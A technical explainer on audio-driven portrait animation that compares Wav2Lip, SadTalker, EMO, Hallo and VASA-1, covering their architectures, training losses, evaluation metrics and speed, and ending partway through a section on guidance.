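# Audio-driven portrait animation with diffusion models: EMO, Hallo and VASA-1

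## The task and the methods before diffusion

Audio-driven portrait animation turns one picture of a face and one recording of a voice into a video of that face speaking or singing. The picture, called the reference image, determines who appears and the background. The recording determines the video's length and, roughly, the lip movements. The system must generate everything else, including head turns, blinks and glances. Common applications are film dubbing, video calls over poor connections and online teaching.

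Three systems changed audio-driven portrait animation in 2024: EMO from Alibaba, Hallo from Fudan University and VASA-1 from Microsoft. All three use diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. EMO and Hallo use diffusion to generate every video frame, while VASA-1 uses it only to generate movement and renders the face separately. Knowing what earlier systems could and could not do makes these designs easier to follow.

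Lip movements must match the audio closely. *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that viewers notice a mismatch lasting only 0.05 to 0.1 seconds. But the lips are also the part of the face that the audio determines best. *EMO* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the mapping from audio to the rest of the head as one-to-many, because the same sentence can go with many plausible head movements and expressions.

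A naive way to train a model to predict head and face movement from audio is to minimise the squared error $\|m-f(a)\|^2$ over many videos, where $a$ is the audio, $m$ the movement in the real video and $f(a)$ the model's prediction. This pushes $f(a)$ towards the average of all movements that accompany $a$. If half the speakers turn left on a certain word and half turn right, the prediction with the lowest error is a head that looks straight ahead. Averaging affects lip movements less, since speakers shape their lips in similar ways, but it leaves heads and eyebrows stiff. A better model has to sample one plausible movement from a distribution.

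The picture is also incomplete. A photograph of a closed mouth doesn't show the teeth, and *EditYourself* (Flynn, Paier and colleagues, 2026) notes that systems working from a single image still generate teeth, wrinkles and gestures that the real person does not have.

### Lip-syncing with a GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each improves by training against the other. Wav2Lip uses a GAN for part of its training. Prajwal and colleagues built it to re-dub existing videos, such as a lecture translated into another language, and most of its design follows from this purpose.

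Wav2Lip generates one frame at a time. Its face encoder receives a reference frame of the speaker stacked with a copy of the target frame in which the lower half of the face is masked. The masked frame supplies the head pose but hides the mouth, which the network must generate. An audio encoder converts a short segment of speech into a vector, and a decoder combines the two encodings into a complete face. Training compares this face with the real frame pixel by pixel.

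The pixel comparison does little to correct the lips, because they account for less than 4% of the total error. In LipGAN, an earlier system from the same group, the lips started to change only about halfway through training. LipGAN had a discriminator for synchrony, but it detected mismatched sound and lips with only 56% accuracy, barely better than chance.

So Prajwal and colleagues trained a separate "expert" on about 29 hours of real video. It is a modified version of SyncNet, a 2016 network by Joon Son Chung and Andrew Zisserman. The expert takes the lower halves of five consecutive frames and the accompanying speech, encodes them as vectors $v$ and $s$, and computes the probability that they belong together:

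$$P_{\text{sync}}=\frac{v\cdot s}{\|v\|\,\|s\|}$$

The generator is penalized by $-\log P_{\text{sync}}$ for each clip. The expert reached 91% accuracy, and its weights stay frozen while the generator trains. When the researchers let the expert keep training on generated faces, its accuracy dropped to about 74%, they thought because it began detecting image flaws instead of timing.

The expert made the lips accurate but sometimes slightly blurred. A second discriminator, trained as in an ordinary GAN, therefore penalises faces that look unreal. In the final loss, the weights are 0.90 for the pixel error, 0.03 for the expert's penalty and 0.07 for the visual discriminator's.

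To dub a video, the network is given each existing frame twice, once whole and once masked. It doesn't have to change the pose, so the new mouth fits back into the video. When the same method is given a single picture, every masked frame is a copy of that picture, so the head and eyes stay still while the mouth moves. In *Diffused Heads*, Stypułkowski, Vougioukas and colleagues (2023) ran a blink detector on videos made this way and found 0.03 blinks per second, compared with 0.53 in the real clips.

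Prajwal and colleagues also used the original SyncNet to score finished videos, and later papers adopted the practice. The score is reported either as a distance between the encodings of lips and sound (lower is better) or as a confidence (higher is better), which is roughly how much better the match is at the best time offset than at other offsets. A known weakness is that generated videos can score better than real ones, although no lips are more in sync than a real speaker's. On LRW, a collection of short broadcast clips, Wav2Lip reached a confidence of 7.49, compared with 6.93 for the real videos. In *DreamTalk*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute the difference to Wav2Lip's training, which used SyncNet as a discriminator. This seems right, since Wav2Lip was optimised for something very close to the metric used to score it.

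### Movement as a list of coefficients

To make the whole head move, Zhang, Cun and colleagues (2023), in *SadTalker*, placed a 3D model of the face between the sound and the picture. A 3D morphable model, or 3DMM, describes a face as an average shape plus weighted deviations:

$$S=\bar S+\alpha U_{\text{id}}+\beta U_{\text{exp}}$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average face, and $U_{\text{id}}$ and $U_{\text{exp}}$ are fixed sets of directions in which faces differ by person and by expression. The 80 numbers in $\alpha$ encode identity, and the 64 in $\beta$ encode expression. Six more give the rotation and position of the head. SadTalker keeps $\alpha$ fixed and generates the other 70 numbers for each frame, so the movement does not depend on the person in the picture.

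Expression and head pose have separate networks because the sound constrains them very differently. ExpNet predicts the expression coefficients from the audio. To make its training targets, Zhang and colleagues run Wav2Lip on the first frame of the real video and extract the coefficients from the result. They don't use the real video's own coefficients because a real face also makes many movements unrelated to the sound, which would interfere with training. With real coefficients as targets, the SyncNet confidence fell from 7.29 to 6.57. ExpNet also receives the expression in the reference image and a separate control signal for blinks.

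SadTalker generates head movement with PoseVAE, a variational autoencoder. This type of network compresses examples into a simple random distribution and can then draw new ones from it. Given the starting pose, the audio and a style label, PoseVAE generates deviations from the starting pose, and a new random draw gives a new head movement. SadTalker thus samples head movement but still predicts lip movement directly. In *VASA-1*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) identify this division as typical of the methods they wanted to replace.

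The last stage converts coefficients into pixels. A mapping network translates the coefficients into 3D keypoints. An existing face-animation model, face-vid2vid, had learned to place these keypoints on faces without labeled training data. Comparing the reference image's keypoints with the desired frame's gives a warping field, which specifies where each part of the picture should move. An image generator applies the warp and renders the frame.

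In a study with 20 participants and 20 videos, SadTalker received 54.8% of the votes for overall naturalness, compared with 14.7% for the runner-up, Audio2Head.

The 70 numbers limit the method because, as Zhang and colleagues concede, a 3DMM does not model variation in the eyes and teeth. Two frames that differ only in where the person is looking have the same coefficients, so the renderer cannot distinguish them, and it has to generate the teeth without coefficients that describe them. Their system also leaves out gaze direction and changes of emotion, so the face shows the same emotion throughout. A better audio network would not fix these problems, because the numbers it predicts cannot represent the missing information.

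### How diffusion works

A diffusion model starts from real data and destroys it in a controlled way. Take a training image $x_0$ and some random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$. The noisy version at step $t$ is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on a fixed schedule, so that the last step is practically pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image, the step number and a condition $c$, such as a text or a voice, and estimates the noise. Training minimises

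$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\right]$$

Training adds a known amount of noise to an image, has the network estimate that noise, and penalises the squared difference between the two. Generating a new image starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the estimated noise each time.

The loss is a squared error, as it was for the stiff average above, but the model reaches its answer in small steps rather than all at once. Early on, when the image is almost all noise, the model's best estimate is a blur of all possibilities, but it takes only a small step towards that blur. The starting noise and the steps already taken make one possibility more likely than the others, and the later estimates fill in that one. This takes longer, since every step requires another run of the network.

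Running all these steps on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Latent diffusion, the method behind the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, uses an autoencoder to compress the image into a smaller numerical description called a latent. Diffusion runs on the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The condition enters through cross-attention. The model computes a query for each location in the latent, and a key and a value for each element of the condition. Each location then receives a mix of the values, weighted by how well their keys match its query. Stable Diffusion uses a text prompt as the condition, which EMO and Hallo replace with audio.

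### The first diffusion models for talking faces

Two works from 2023 applied diffusion to talking faces before EMO, at opposite ends of the pipeline. One of them, Diffused Heads, used it to generate the pixels. Stypułkowski and colleagues were dissatisfied with GANs, which are hard to train and prone to mode collapse, where the generator reproduces little of the variety in the data. Their model denoises one frame of 128 by 128 pixels at a time. It receives the noisy frame, the reference image and the two preceding frames, which they called motion frames. Without the motion frames, expressions changed almost at random from frame to frame. The audio scales and shifts the network's internal features, and an extra loss term gives more weight to the mouth.

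Diffused Heads has no 3D model to limit what it can show, and it produced blinks and head movements from sound alone. The researchers asked 140 people to judge whether 30 clips were real or fake. Participants judged 69% of the Diffused Heads clips to be real, compared with 35% of those from the GAN method PC-AVS and 64% of the genuine ones. The generated clips may have scored higher than the genuine ones because the dataset's makers had cropped the genuine clips in a way that made them jitter, so the smoother fakes looked more natural. The result is encouraging, but the resolution and the use of only ten clips of each kind limit what it shows.

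Video quality declined with length. During training, the motion frames come from real video, but during generation they are the model's own slightly distorted output, so errors accumulate from frame to frame. Converting the motion frames to greyscale helped on the more varied dataset by making the model take the person's appearance from the reference image, but quality still broke down after eight or nine seconds.

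DreamTalk, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, kept the 3DMM and applied diffusion to its expression coefficients. The network predicts the clean coefficients instead of the noise. This is a small change, because either can be computed from the other when $x_t$ is known. The network takes a window of audio and a short reference video that sets the speaking style. Head movement comes from a real video or another method, and a separate renderer draws the face.

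Ma and colleagues provide a direct test of the averaging argument. They built two versions of the DreamTalk component that infers speaking style from the voice and the portrait, one as a diffusion model and the other as an ordinary regression. A classifier assigned 78.6% of the diffusion model's results to the right style, compared with 55.1% for the regression and 92.5% for real recordings. The test concerns a summary of style rather than the movement itself, but the gap is large and in the expected direction.

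DreamTalk's coefficients and renderer limited its results. Teeth flicker during strong expressions, and the face does not blink under a constant style reference unless someone adds blinks afterwards. Some of the reference speaker's identity can also leak into the result.

### What the scores measure

Besides the SyncNet score, papers in this field report three statistical distances, and for all of them lower is better. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, passes real and generated images through Inception, a standard image-recognition network, and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

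$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The Fréchet Video Distance, or FVD, does the same with features of whole video clips, so it also reflects unnatural motion. The two metrics can rank the same method very differently. In the LRW comparison by Stypułkowski and colleagues, Wav2Lip had the best FID of all methods (2.83) and the worst FVD (366). It left most of each frame as an untouched photograph, which improves FID, but this also kept most of the face from moving, which worsens FVD.

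Tian and colleagues introduced the third distance, E-FID, to measure expressiveness. They extract expression coefficients from real and generated videos by 3D face reconstruction and compute the Fréchet distance between the two sets. Since E-FID relies on the same kind of coefficients as SadTalker, it presumably misses much of what those coefficients miss. Its rankings also do not always match viewers' ratings. On HDTF, a set of high-resolution talking-head videos, SadTalker had a lower (better) E-FID than DreamTalk, 0.503 against 2.257, but the 20 participants in the same paper's user study rated DreamTalk more vivid, at 3.22 out of 5 against 2.34.

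Values from different papers are not comparable, even when the metric and the dataset have the same name. For example, the SadTalker paper, *EMO* (Tian and colleagues) and *Hallo* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) each report their own scores for SadTalker on HDTF.

| SadTalker on HDTF, as scored by | FID | FVD | SyncNet confidence (real video) | E-FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (SadTalker) | 22.06 | – | 7.29 (8.21) | – |
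| Tian and colleagues (EMO) | 10.31 | 214.98 | 4.82 (7.3) | 0.503 |
| Xu and colleagues (Hallo) | 22.34 | 203.86 | 7.89 (8.70) | 9.776 |

The E-FID values differ by a factor of nearly twenty. Different test clips could explain some of that, but they are unlikely to be the main reason because the FVD values are within about 5% of each other. The definition of E-FID seems to be the likelier cause, since Xu and colleagues describe theirs as based on features from the Inception network, not on expression coefficients. Even the real videos get different SyncNet scores in the three papers, so scores should be compared only within the same table.

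## How EMO and Hallo generate every frame

Alibaba's EMO (February 2024) uses one diffusion model to generate the frames from a picture and a recording, without the movement coefficients that SadTalker and DreamTalk use. Tian and colleagues built it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which draws convincing faces but has no audio input and makes one image at a time.

### One clip through EMO

EMO generates video in clips of 12 frames. Each clip lasts 0.4 seconds at the 30 frames per second of its training videos, so a one-minute song takes 150 clips. Each clip starts as 12 latents of pure noise. EMO denoises all 12 together in 40 steps, using a version of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, a network that shrinks its input through a series of layers and then enlarges it again.

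The audio features come from wav2vec, a network pretrained on speech. EMO combines the outputs of several wav2vec layers. Early layers carry more of the rhythm and emotion, while later layers carry more of the words, according to *Wan-S2V* (2025), the report on a later Alibaba system that reuses the idea. Each video frame also receives the audio features of the two frames before it and the two after it, because people start some movements early, such as opening the mouth to inhale before speaking. Every location in the latent draws on these features through added cross-attention layers.

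The person's appearance comes from ReferenceNet, a network designed at Alibaba for animating whole bodies (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2023, *Animate Anyone*). Most earlier methods encoded the reference image with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP's image encoder works on only 224 by 224 pixels, and its training favours general meaning over fine detail. ReferenceNet is instead a second copy of the U-Net, with the same starting weights. Because both networks have the same layers, their features are directly comparable, and the U-Net can use matching detail from the reference image at every layer. ReferenceNet adds about as many parameters as the U-Net but little computing time, because it runs once per clip while the U-Net runs at every denoising step.

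With only these parts, the 12 latents would become 12 unrelated portraits. Temporal layers connect them by letting each location attend to the same location in the other frames. To connect one clip to the next, EMO passes the last four finished frames, called motion frames, through ReferenceNet and gives their features to the temporal layers along with the new frames. No clip comes before the first one, so its motion frames are all zeros. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that visible jumps can still occur where clips join.

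### Weak controls and staged training

The model samples movement separately for each clip, so the head could sway in one and barely move in the next. A sequence of 3DMM poses would prevent this but would bring back the limits of the coefficients, so Tian and colleagues chose two looser controls.

One control is a mask of the region where the face may appear. During training, the mask covers every position the face occupies in the clip, so it leaves room for movement. A small network encodes the mask and adds it to the noisy latents. A wider mask produces more swaying, and a taller one produces more nodding. The face sometimes moves outside the mask.

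The other control is head speed. EMO divides the range of rotation speeds into buckets, each with a centre $c_i$ and a radius $r_i$, and describes the speed $w$ of a frame by one number per bucket:

$$s_i=\tanh\left(\frac{3(w-c_i)}{r_i}\right)$$

The value is near −1 when the head moves much more slowly than the bucket's central speed, 0 at that speed, and near 1 when it moves much faster. The buckets are coarse because speed estimates from ordinary video are noisy. When generating, the user sets one constant speed for the whole video. The control is weak, since raising the setting from 0.1 to 1.9 increased the measured average speed only from 0.878 to 1.246. The speed layers did steady the head, though, reducing the variance of average speed between clips from 0.134 to at most 0.058.

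Training has three stages. In the first, the U-Net, ReferenceNet and the mask encoder learn to reconstruct a single frame of a person, using another frame from the same video as reference. The second stage adds the temporal and audio layers and trains on runs of 16 frames, the first four of which serve as motion frames. The third adds the speed layers and trains only these and the temporal layers. The audio layers stay frozen because head speed correlates with expression and mouth movement, and all three depend on the voice. A model that receives both speed and audio could therefore rely on the speed and make less use of the audio. When Tian and colleagues trained the speed and audio layers together, the audio lost some of its influence over the movement.

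### EMO's results

Tian and colleagues tested EMO on people from HDTF who did not appear in the training data. In a separate study, 20 people rated videos from 1 to 5, viewing all the methods' results at once for each pairing of picture and sound.

| | FVD | E-FID | SyncNet confidence | Viewers: lip sync | Viewers: vividness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Lip | 407.93 | 0.693 | 5.79 | 3.90 | 1.66 |
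| SadTalker | 214.98 | 0.503 | 4.82 | 3.38 | 2.34 |
| DreamTalk | 619.05 | 2.257 | 3.43 | 4.05 | 3.22 |
| EMO | 67.66 | 0.116 | 3.89 | 4.17 | 4.38 |
| EMO without the 250 hours | 102.78 | 0.215 | 5.02 | – | – |
| Real video | – | – | 7.3 | – | – |

EMO's FVD is less than a third of SadTalker's, and its lead in vividness is large. Lip sync is harder to judge because the SyncNet scores don't match the viewers' ratings. EMO's SyncNet confidence is well below that of Wav2Lip and SadTalker, and DreamTalk's is the lowest in the table, but the viewers ranked EMO first and DreamTalk second. With 20 raters, EMO's lead of 0.12 over DreamTalk could easily be chance, but the viewers clearly did not find EMO's lip sync as poor as its SyncNet score suggests. On a second test set of about 1,000 expressive internet clips, with a lot of singing, generated videos again had higher SyncNet scores than the real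 ones (2.74 for EMO and 4.14 for Wav2Lip, against 2.69).

The training data explain part of the low score. Tian and colleagues had collected about 250 hours of speech, film and singing from the internet. When they trained on public datasets alone, SyncNet confidence rose from 3.89 to 5.02, while FVD and E-FID got worse. The comparison is not quite clean, since the public-data run included a dataset that the main run did not use. Varied, emotional footage plausibly teaches the model livelier movement but less of the clear articulation of HDTF's speakers, most of whom are news anchors and spokespeople. Even without the internet footage, EMO's FVD was less than half of SadTalker's.

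The collected videos also caused some of EMO's failures. People tend to gesture when their voices show strong emotion, so emotional audio can make EMO draw hands and other body parts. Only 3% of the training frames contain hands, and the generated hands are often malformed. Subtitles in the training videos lead to caption-like marks in some results. Users also cannot choose an emotion, because EMO infers the expression from the tone of the voice.

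### Hallo divides the face into regions

Fudan University's Hallo (June 2024) keeps most of this design, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReferenceNet and wav2vec. It generates 14 frames at a time and uses two motion frames. Its main change is to the audio cross-attention, where it marks in advance which regions of the picture follow the sound, instead of leaving the network to learn this without help as EMO does.

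A landmark detector finds the lips and the face in the reference image and draws a box around each. From the boxes, Xu and colleagues derive three masks. The lip mask $M_{\text{lip}}$ is the lip box, the expression mask $M_{\text{exp}}$ is the face box without the lips, and the pose mask is $M_{\text{pose}}=1-M_{\text{exp}}$. By this formula the pose region includes the lips as well as the background. Hallo computes the audio cross-attention once, giving an output $o$, and then recombines three masked copies of it:

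$$\text{Conv}_1(o\odot M_{\text{lip}})+\text{Conv}_2(o\odot M_{\text{exp}})+\text{Conv}_3(o\odot M_{\text{pose}})$$

Each region has its own learned convolution, so the sound can affect the lips differently from the rest of the picture. Users can also change how much weight each region gets. More weight on the lips improves lip sync but slightly lowers image quality.

With ordinary cross-attention, Hallo reached a SyncNet confidence of 6.499 on HDTF. The three masked branches raised it to 7.750 and improved FVD from 193.1 to 173.5. When Xu and colleagues added only one branch to the ordinary attention, the lip branch gave a confidence of 7.187 and the expression branch 7.072, but the pose branch gave 6.436, no better than ordinary attention alone. The benefit thus seems to come from treating the face separately.

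| Scores on HDTF | FID | FVD | E-FID | SyncNet confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio2Head | 37.776 | 239.860 | 17.103 | 8.024 |
| SadTalker | 22.340 | 203.860 | 9.776 | 7.885 |
| DreamTalk | 78.147 | 790.660 | 15.696 | 6.376 |
| Hallo | 20.545 | 173.497 | 7.951 | 7.750 |
| Real video | – | – | – | 8.700 |

Two older systems without diffusion score higher than Hallo in these results, which therefore do not support the caption, where Xu and colleagues credit Hallo with "superior lip synchronization performance". Hallo does have the highest confidence on the two other test sets, CelebV (7.191 against SadTalker's 6.922) and the team's own internet videos (6.924 against 6.613). The comparison covered only publicly available implementations, which excluded EMO, so the results do not show whether EMO or Hallo is better.

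### Landmarks return

*AniPortrait* (Wei, Yang and Wang, 2024), from Tencent, kept intermediate representations. It predicts a 3D face mesh and head pose from the audio, projects them to 2D facial landmarks, and uses a diffusion model with a ReferenceNet to turn the landmarks into video. The landmarks are easy to edit, but the 3D training data are expensive, and the mesh predictor was trained on less than an hour of recordings of one speaker. Wei and colleagues admitted that the faces still looked uncanny and planned to switch to EMO's direct approach.

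In *EchoMimic*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained one model on both audio and facial landmarks, randomly leaving out the landmarks for parts of the face such as the eyes or mouth. Users can then supply landmarks for the eyes, for example, and let the audio control the mouth. On HDTF, FVD was 492.8 with audio alone, 156.5 with landmarks alone and 181.7 with audio plus all landmarks except the mouth. Landmarks taken from a real video already contain its movement, which by itself lowers the FVD, so these figures do not show that landmarks make a face more lifelike.

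In *Loopy*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2024) at ByteDance drew the opposite conclusion and removed even EMO's weak controls. They argue that models come to follow the mask and speed signals instead of learning natural movement from the audio. They attribute the need for such controls to existing systems using fewer than five motion frames, which cover about 0.2 seconds, too little to tell whether a blink is due. Loopy covers more than 100 past frames, or about five seconds. To limit computation, it takes four frames from each of five segments, which double in length as they go further back.

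### Hallo2 and long videos

The build-up of errors that spoiled Diffused Heads videos within seconds also limits Hallo. *Hallo2* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in four-minute videos. On CelebV, Hallo's FVD rose to 1088, compared with 588 for SadTalker, which renders every frame from the original picture, so its errors don't build up.

Hallo2 deliberately corrupts the motion frames by deleting a random quarter of their small patches and adding Gaussian noise to the rest. The remaining patches still show how the head was moving but don't show its appearance reliably, so the model has to rely on the reference image for that, as with the greyscale frames in Diffused Heads. Hallo2's FVD on the four-minute CelebV videos was 477, compared with 491 when it only deleted patches and 985 when it only added noise, so deleting patches accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

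Hallo2 adds a separate network that enlarges the finished frames from 512 by 512 pixels to up to 4096 by 4096. The network rebuilds each frame from a learned dictionary of high-quality image fragments, and temporal layers keep the added detail from flickering. Hallo2 also lets text prompts change the expression during the video, providing emotional control that EMO lacks. Cui and colleagues left the enlargement step out of their numerical comparisons, so the scores don't measure the quality of the 4K video.

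### From the U-Net to the transformer

All these systems extend a model of still images. In EMO's temporal layers, each location attends only to the same location in other frames. This suits a centred head but not a hand or a car that moves across the picture. Chen and colleagues wrote that, for a similar reason, EchoMimic was not a genuine video framework, and they named the diffusion transformer as a next step. A diffusion transformer divides the latent of a whole clip into patches. In its full form, each patch attends to every other patch across space and time.

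*Hallo3* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces Stable Diffusion with CogVideoX, a transformer already trained to generate video from text, and produces 49 frames at a time. It keeps the ideas behind the old components, which did not fit the new network. A second stack of 42 transformer layers replaces ReferenceNet, and cross-attention still adds the audio. SyncNet confidence was 4.6 with cross-attention and near 1.4 with other ways of adding the audio. The last two frames of each clip still serve as motion frames, although using only one gave much better lip sync in the team's test (6.889 against 4.601) at almost the same FVD.

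On HDTF, Hallo3 improved slightly on Hallo's FVD (160.8 against 173.5) but had a lower SyncNet confidence (7.252 against 7.750). Cui and colleagues attribute the lower confidence to training videos with large head and body movements, a trade-off similar to the one in EMO's data. On 34 harder cases with side views, unusual headwear and moving backgrounds, Hallo3 had better lip sync (6.154 against 4.654) and more than three times as much background movement, but the team chose this small set to show these abilities. Hallo3 also differs from Hallo in its training data and base model, so the results do not isolate the effect of the transformer.

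By 2026 transformers had largely replaced the U-Net. *EARTalking* (2026) describes them as a mainstream approach in video generation and notes that EchoMimicV3 had switched to one. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (October 2026) compares its four models with seven other open systems, and all eleven use video diffusion transformers. Flynn and colleagues attribute the change to transformers' better scaling and use of global context. Access to large pretrained video models probably mattered just as much. A team that starts from one has a model that can already generate moving bodies, objects and camera motion, and mainly has to make it respond to the voice. *OmniHuman-1* (2025), for example, covers everything from close-ups to full bodies, with gestures and handled objects.

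The newer designs also simplify EMO's. In Wan-S2V, the reference image, the motion frames and the new frames form a single sequence of patches, with no separate ReferenceNet. The system compresses older motion frames more strongly, so it can use frames from further back without too much computation. In Alibaba's own comparison on EMTD, a set of mostly solo speakers, Wan-S2V had a much better FID (15.66 against 27.28) than EMO2, a successor to EMO that first generates hand movement from the audio. The FVDs were practically equal, and EMO2 was slightly ahead on SyncNet confidence (4.58 against 4.51) and E-FID (0.218 against 0.283).

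## How VASA-1 generates movement, and how real-time speed was reached

Like SadTalker, Microsoft's VASA-1 (April 2024) uses one model to generate movement from the audio and another to render the face. SadTalker describes movement with 70 coefficients that come from a ready-made 3D face model and leave out gaze. For VASA-1, Xu and colleagues instead trained a network to learn a description of movement from videos, and then trained a diffusion model to generate movement in that form.

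### The face encoder and decoder

VASA-1's encoders split a picture of a face into four parts. The appearance volume $V^{\text{app}}$ is a 3D grid of image features that describes the face in a standard frontal pose. The identity code $z^{\text{id}}$ describes who the person is, and $z^{\text{pose}}$ gives the head pose. A single facial dynamics code $z^{\text{dyn}}$ covers lips, expression, gaze and blinks. A decoder $D$ turns the four parts back into an image. To animate a portrait, VASA-1 computes the appearance volume and identity code once and gives the decoder new pose and dynamics codes for every frame. As in SadTalker, every frame starts from the original picture, so image errors should not build up.

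The architecture comes from *MegaPortraits* (Drobyshev, Chelishev and colleagues, 2022), a Samsung system that transfers movement from a video to a portrait. Drobyshev and colleagues trained the network on pairs of frames from the same video. It takes the appearance from the first frame and the movement from the second, and has to reproduce the second. It warps the appearance features into the frontal pose, warps them again into the required pose and expression, flattens them to 2D and converts them to pixels. This needs no labels for expressions, but because the second frame is both the source of the movement and the correct answer, the network can pass hair, lighting or sunglasses through the motion code. To prevent this, Drobyshev and colleagues also transferred each movement to a different person and trained the motion code to stay the same.

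Xu and colleagues found that these losses did not separate facial dynamics from head pose well enough, and added two more. One takes frames $i$ and $j$ from the same video and builds the same image in two ways:

$$D(V_j^{\text{app}},z_j^{\text{id}},z_i^{\text{pose}},z_j^{\text{dyn}})\quad\text{and}\quad D(V_i^{\text{app}},z_i^{\text{id}},z_i^{\text{pose}},z_j^{\text{dyn}})$$

Both images should show the same person with the pose of frame $i$ and the expression of frame $j$, so training penalises any difference between them. If the dynamics code contained some of the head pose, the two images would not match. Without this loss, the network transferred side glances and lopsided mouths poorly, which tend to occur when the head is turned or tilted.

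The other loss transfers one person's movement to another person's face and uses a face-recognition network to check that the identity stays the same. It raised average identity similarity from 0.72 to 0.80 in 5,400 test clips. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the test measures much the same thing as the loss.

VASA-1 uses diffusion in place of older methods for generating movement, but not in the decoder that produces the pixels, which was probably trained as a GAN. Xu and colleagues write that they adapted their basic losses from MegaPortraits, but they do not list them. Drobyshev and colleagues trained the MegaPortraits base model with a discriminator that judges patches of the image at several scales, so it is likely, though not confirmed, that VASA-1's decoder was also trained against a discriminator.

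### Generating the movement

The diffusion model is a transformer with eight layers and 29 million parameters, compared with about 200 million for the encoders and decoder. It works on a window of consecutive frames, each described only by its pose and dynamics codes. It denoises the whole window in 50 steps. Like DreamTalk's network, it predicts the clean movement instead of the noise.

Lips, expression and head pose all come from this one model, not from separate ones as in SadTalker. The audio features come from wav2vec 2.0, and the model accepts three optional controls:

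- **Gaze:** two angles for the main direction in which the person looks.
- **Distance:** how far the head is from the camera.
- **Emotion:** an offset that strengthens or moderately changes the emotion in the voice. Xu and colleagues did not design it to produce an emotion that contradicts the audio.

The model also receives the audio and movement from the end of the previous window, which serve the same purpose as EMO's motion frames. Training omits this history half the time so that the model can generate the first window of a video, which has no previous window.

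Xu and colleagues trained the face encoders and decoder on VoxCeleb2, a public collection of talking-face videos of about 6,000 people. For the diffusion model, they added their own recordings of about 3,500 more people, for a total of roughly 500,000 short clips. Training took about ten days on a workstation with four GPUs.

### Why VASA-1 is faster than EMO

EMO needs 18 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to generate a clip of 12 frames, according to the supplement by Tian and colleagues. One minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, or 150 clips, so it takes

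$$150\times 18\ \text{s}=2700\ \text{s}=45\ \text{minutes}$$

Their main text gives about 15 seconds per clip, which would bring the total to 37.5 minutes. VASA-1 generates 45 frames per second on an Nvidia RTX 4090, so the same 1,800 frames take 40 seconds. The ratio of nearly 70 is approximate, because the A100 is a data-centre chip and the RTX 4090 is a consumer graphics card.

VASA-1 is faster than EMO because each denoising step has much less to process, even though VASA-1 uses 50 steps and EMO uses 40. At 512 × 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion's latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers per frame, and EMO runs its large U-Net on all of them at every step. VASA-1 runs a small transformer on one short motion code per frame, and its decoder then draws each frame once.

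Image size therefore affects the two designs differently. Xu and colleagues at Fudan timed Hallo, which also denoises whole frames, at 1.63 seconds for 512 by 512 pixels and 10.29 seconds for 1024 by 1024. In VASA-1, a larger image would slow only the decoder. Drawing a face without diffusion can also be very fast. Drobyshev and colleagues trained a version of their renderer that ran at 130 frames per second, though it was restricted to a few dozen fixed faces.

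In live use, VASA-1 generates 40 frames per second, with a starting delay of 170 milliseconds. This made it suitable for conversation in 2024, unlike EMO and Hallo.

### Results and limits

Xu and colleagues at Microsoft tested VASA-1 on 32 one-minute clips of 17 people, mostly from online coaching and lectures. Besides FVD and SyncNet, they used two measures of head movement. The first, head motion, is the average change in head angle between neighbouring frames. The second, CAPP, which they introduced, uses a network trained to recognise matching pairs of sound and movement to measure how well the head movement fits the audio. Shifting real audio by three frames reduced the CAPP score from 0.608 to 0.069, so CAPP is sensitive to timing.

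| One-minute clips | FVD | SyncNet confidence | CAPP | Head motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakeItTalk | 304.83 | −0.123 | 0.002 | 0.190 |
| Audio2Head | 209.77 | 5.992 | 0.205 | 0.239 |
| SadTalker | 214.51 | 5.501 | 0.383 | 0.252 |
| VASA-1 | 105.88 | 7.957 | 0.465 | 0.316 |
| VASA-1, 10% of the data | 147.40 | 7.990 | 0.441 | 0.229 |
| Real video | 29.25 | 7.192 | 0.559 | 0.405 |

VASA-1's FVD is half of SadTalker's but still more than three times that of real video. Its heads move more than those of the older systems but less than those in real video. The gap with real video was larger on shorter clips from VoxCeleb2, where VASA-1 scored 0.304 for head motion and real video scored 0.505.

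The version of VASA-1 trained on a tenth of the data had lip sync as good as the full version's, but its heads moved less than SadTalker's and Audio2Head's. This contradicts the paper's statement that the version trained on less data still outperforms earlier methods in motion intensity.

The comparison covers only three older systems, none of which uses diffusion. Xu and colleagues mention EMO as concurrent work and describe it as slow, but they do not test against it or report viewer ratings, so there is no direct evidence on whether EMO or VASA-1 looks more lifelike.

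VASA-1 shows people only down to the torso. It doesn't model the separate movement of hair and clothing, and skin texture can appear stuck in place while the face moves. These limits come from the renderer, so better motion codes would not remove them. A later Microsoft system, VASA-3D, uses VASA-1's motion codes to animate a 3D head that viewers can see from different angles.

### Guidance and its trade-offs

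Both kinds of system use guidance to make the video follow the audio more closely. During training, the model sometimes receives no audio, so it also learns to predict movement without it. When generating, VASA-1 compares the two predictions and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat X^0=\Big(1+\sum_{c}\lambda_c\Big)H(X^t,t,C)-\sum_{c}\lambda_c\,H(X^t,t,C|_{c=\emptyset})$$

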